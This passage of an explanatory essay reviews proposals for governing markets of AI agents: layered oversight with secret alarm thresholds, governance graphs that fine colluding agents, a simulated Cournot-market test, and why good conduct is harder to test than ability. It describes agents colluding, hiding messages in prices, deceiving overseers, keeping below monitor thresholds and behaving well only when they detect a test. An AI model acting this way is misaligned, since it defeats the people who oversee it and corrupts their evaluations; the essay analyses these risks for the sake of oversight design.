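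Under one measure, an agent might have to pay a deposit before taking on a risky job, and would lose the deposit if an independent overseer found that the agent had been negligent. An agent that filled a shared database with material 95 per cent identical to what was already there would pay a high fee, because near-duplicates slow down searches for everyone else. Monitors would keep some alarm thresholds secret, since capable agents could otherwise learn to stay just below them. Monitors would also watch for groups of agents whose combined abilities were developing into patchwork AGI.

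The layers protect one another only if they tend to fail for different reasons. An agent that could deceive the tester who approved it might also deceive the overseer who watches it. Safety checks cost money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones unless customers paid extra for certified safety. Whoever controlled the market's central machinery, whether a company or the agents themselves, could disable its protections. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say that many of their measures still need to be developed. Their paper proposes a design and reports no trial of the four layers together.

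Pierucci and colleagues build on this design. They observe that telling a model "do not collude" gives it a norm with no penalty, and they propose turning norms into rules by adding an "or else". One possible rule is that a pricing service must not agree on output with a competitor, or else it loses access to the market for a day.

A governance graph represents the penalties for agents that break the rules. In one version, an agent can be active, under warning, fined or suspended. A violation moves it one step towards suspension, and good conduct can return it to active status. A public document states the rules, one program checks the agents' actions and messages against them, and another imposes the penalties. None of this requires access to a model's internals.

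The theory behind the graph is that a penalty S changes an agent's utility from u to

u′ = u − S

so breaking a rule stops being worthwhile once S exceeds the most an agent could gain by it. In the tile market, collusion earns each company an extra $2,000 a day, so a fine of more than $2,000 should deter it if monitors catch every case. If they catch one case in ten, the fine has to exceed $20,000.

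Pierucci and colleagues' claim that this works whatever an agent's internal goals are seems too strong. The formula subtracts the penalty from the agent's *own* utility, so setting a large enough penalty requires some idea of how much the agent values breaking the rule and how much it minds being fined. That is easy enough for a service that maximises income, but much harder for an agent with an unknown goal, which might accept any fine.

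They also claim that as a network grows, their approach gets easier compared with inspecting agents. A network of 1,000 agents has 499,500 pairs whose joint behaviour would need checking, whereas someone can check the rules once and then monitor 1,000 agents. But neither of the two tile services looks suspicious until someone compares them, so monitors may have to examine many of those pairs too. They would also have to find messages that agents had hidden in prices or product descriptions.

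The proposal has had one experimental test. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, ran simulated Cournot markets in which AI agents could collude by dividing up the products. They compared markets with no governance, with only a written ban on collusion, and with rules enforced through a governance graph. Enforcement reduced collusion compared with both alternatives. This is good evidence that penalties can work better than instructions alone. However, the experimenters knew which offence to look for and could see what every agent produced. Pierucci and colleagues plan to study credit markets and the spread of fake news next, where offences may be harder to recognise.

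### Why good conduct is harder to test than ability

Monitoring matters because tests before release can establish what a system can do more easily than how it will behave. If a pool of services designs a working heat shield without being given the design, that success shows it can design one, even if later failures show that it is unreliable. But no number of harmless answers can show that a system will never do harm, because it may still do harm in a new situation.

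Statistical testing gives only limited assurance. A system that broke a safety rule in 3 out of every 1,000 requests would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing 1,000 independent tests without a violation. A clean record on 1,000 tests is therefore reasonable evidence that the true rate is no higher than 3 in 1,000. But if the system then handles a million requests a day, that rate would mean 3,000 violations a day. The estimate also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the requests the system will receive in use.

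That assumption fails if the system can recognise a test. According to Pierucci and colleagues, benchmarks of situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) show that models can act differently in tests and in real use. The benchmarks don't measure how often a given model does so, but a model that behaved well whenever it detected a test could pass a million tests and still be dangerous.

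A system can hide an ability during a test, but it can't fake one it lacks. It can easily fake good conduct, though, because it only has to behave well until the test ends.

Claims of *general* intelligence also go beyond the tasks anyone has tested, so testing capability involves some extrapolation too. But mistakes about capability usually have different consequences from mistakes about alignment. If a pool turns out to be unable to translate Hungarian, it is slightly less general than people thought, whereas if it sabotages one launch in 10,000, it could kill the passengers despite its excellent record on the other 9,999. A behavioural standard may therefore be good enough for judging capability but not alignment, even though alignment is also a matter of what a system does.

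Dividing the work among services only partly addresses the risk that a system will behave differently when tested. Engineers can read the messages between components, and Drexler's fixed services can't remember an examiner or carry a plan from one job to the next. But a service without memory can still behave differently in a test if it detects something in the request that gives the test away.
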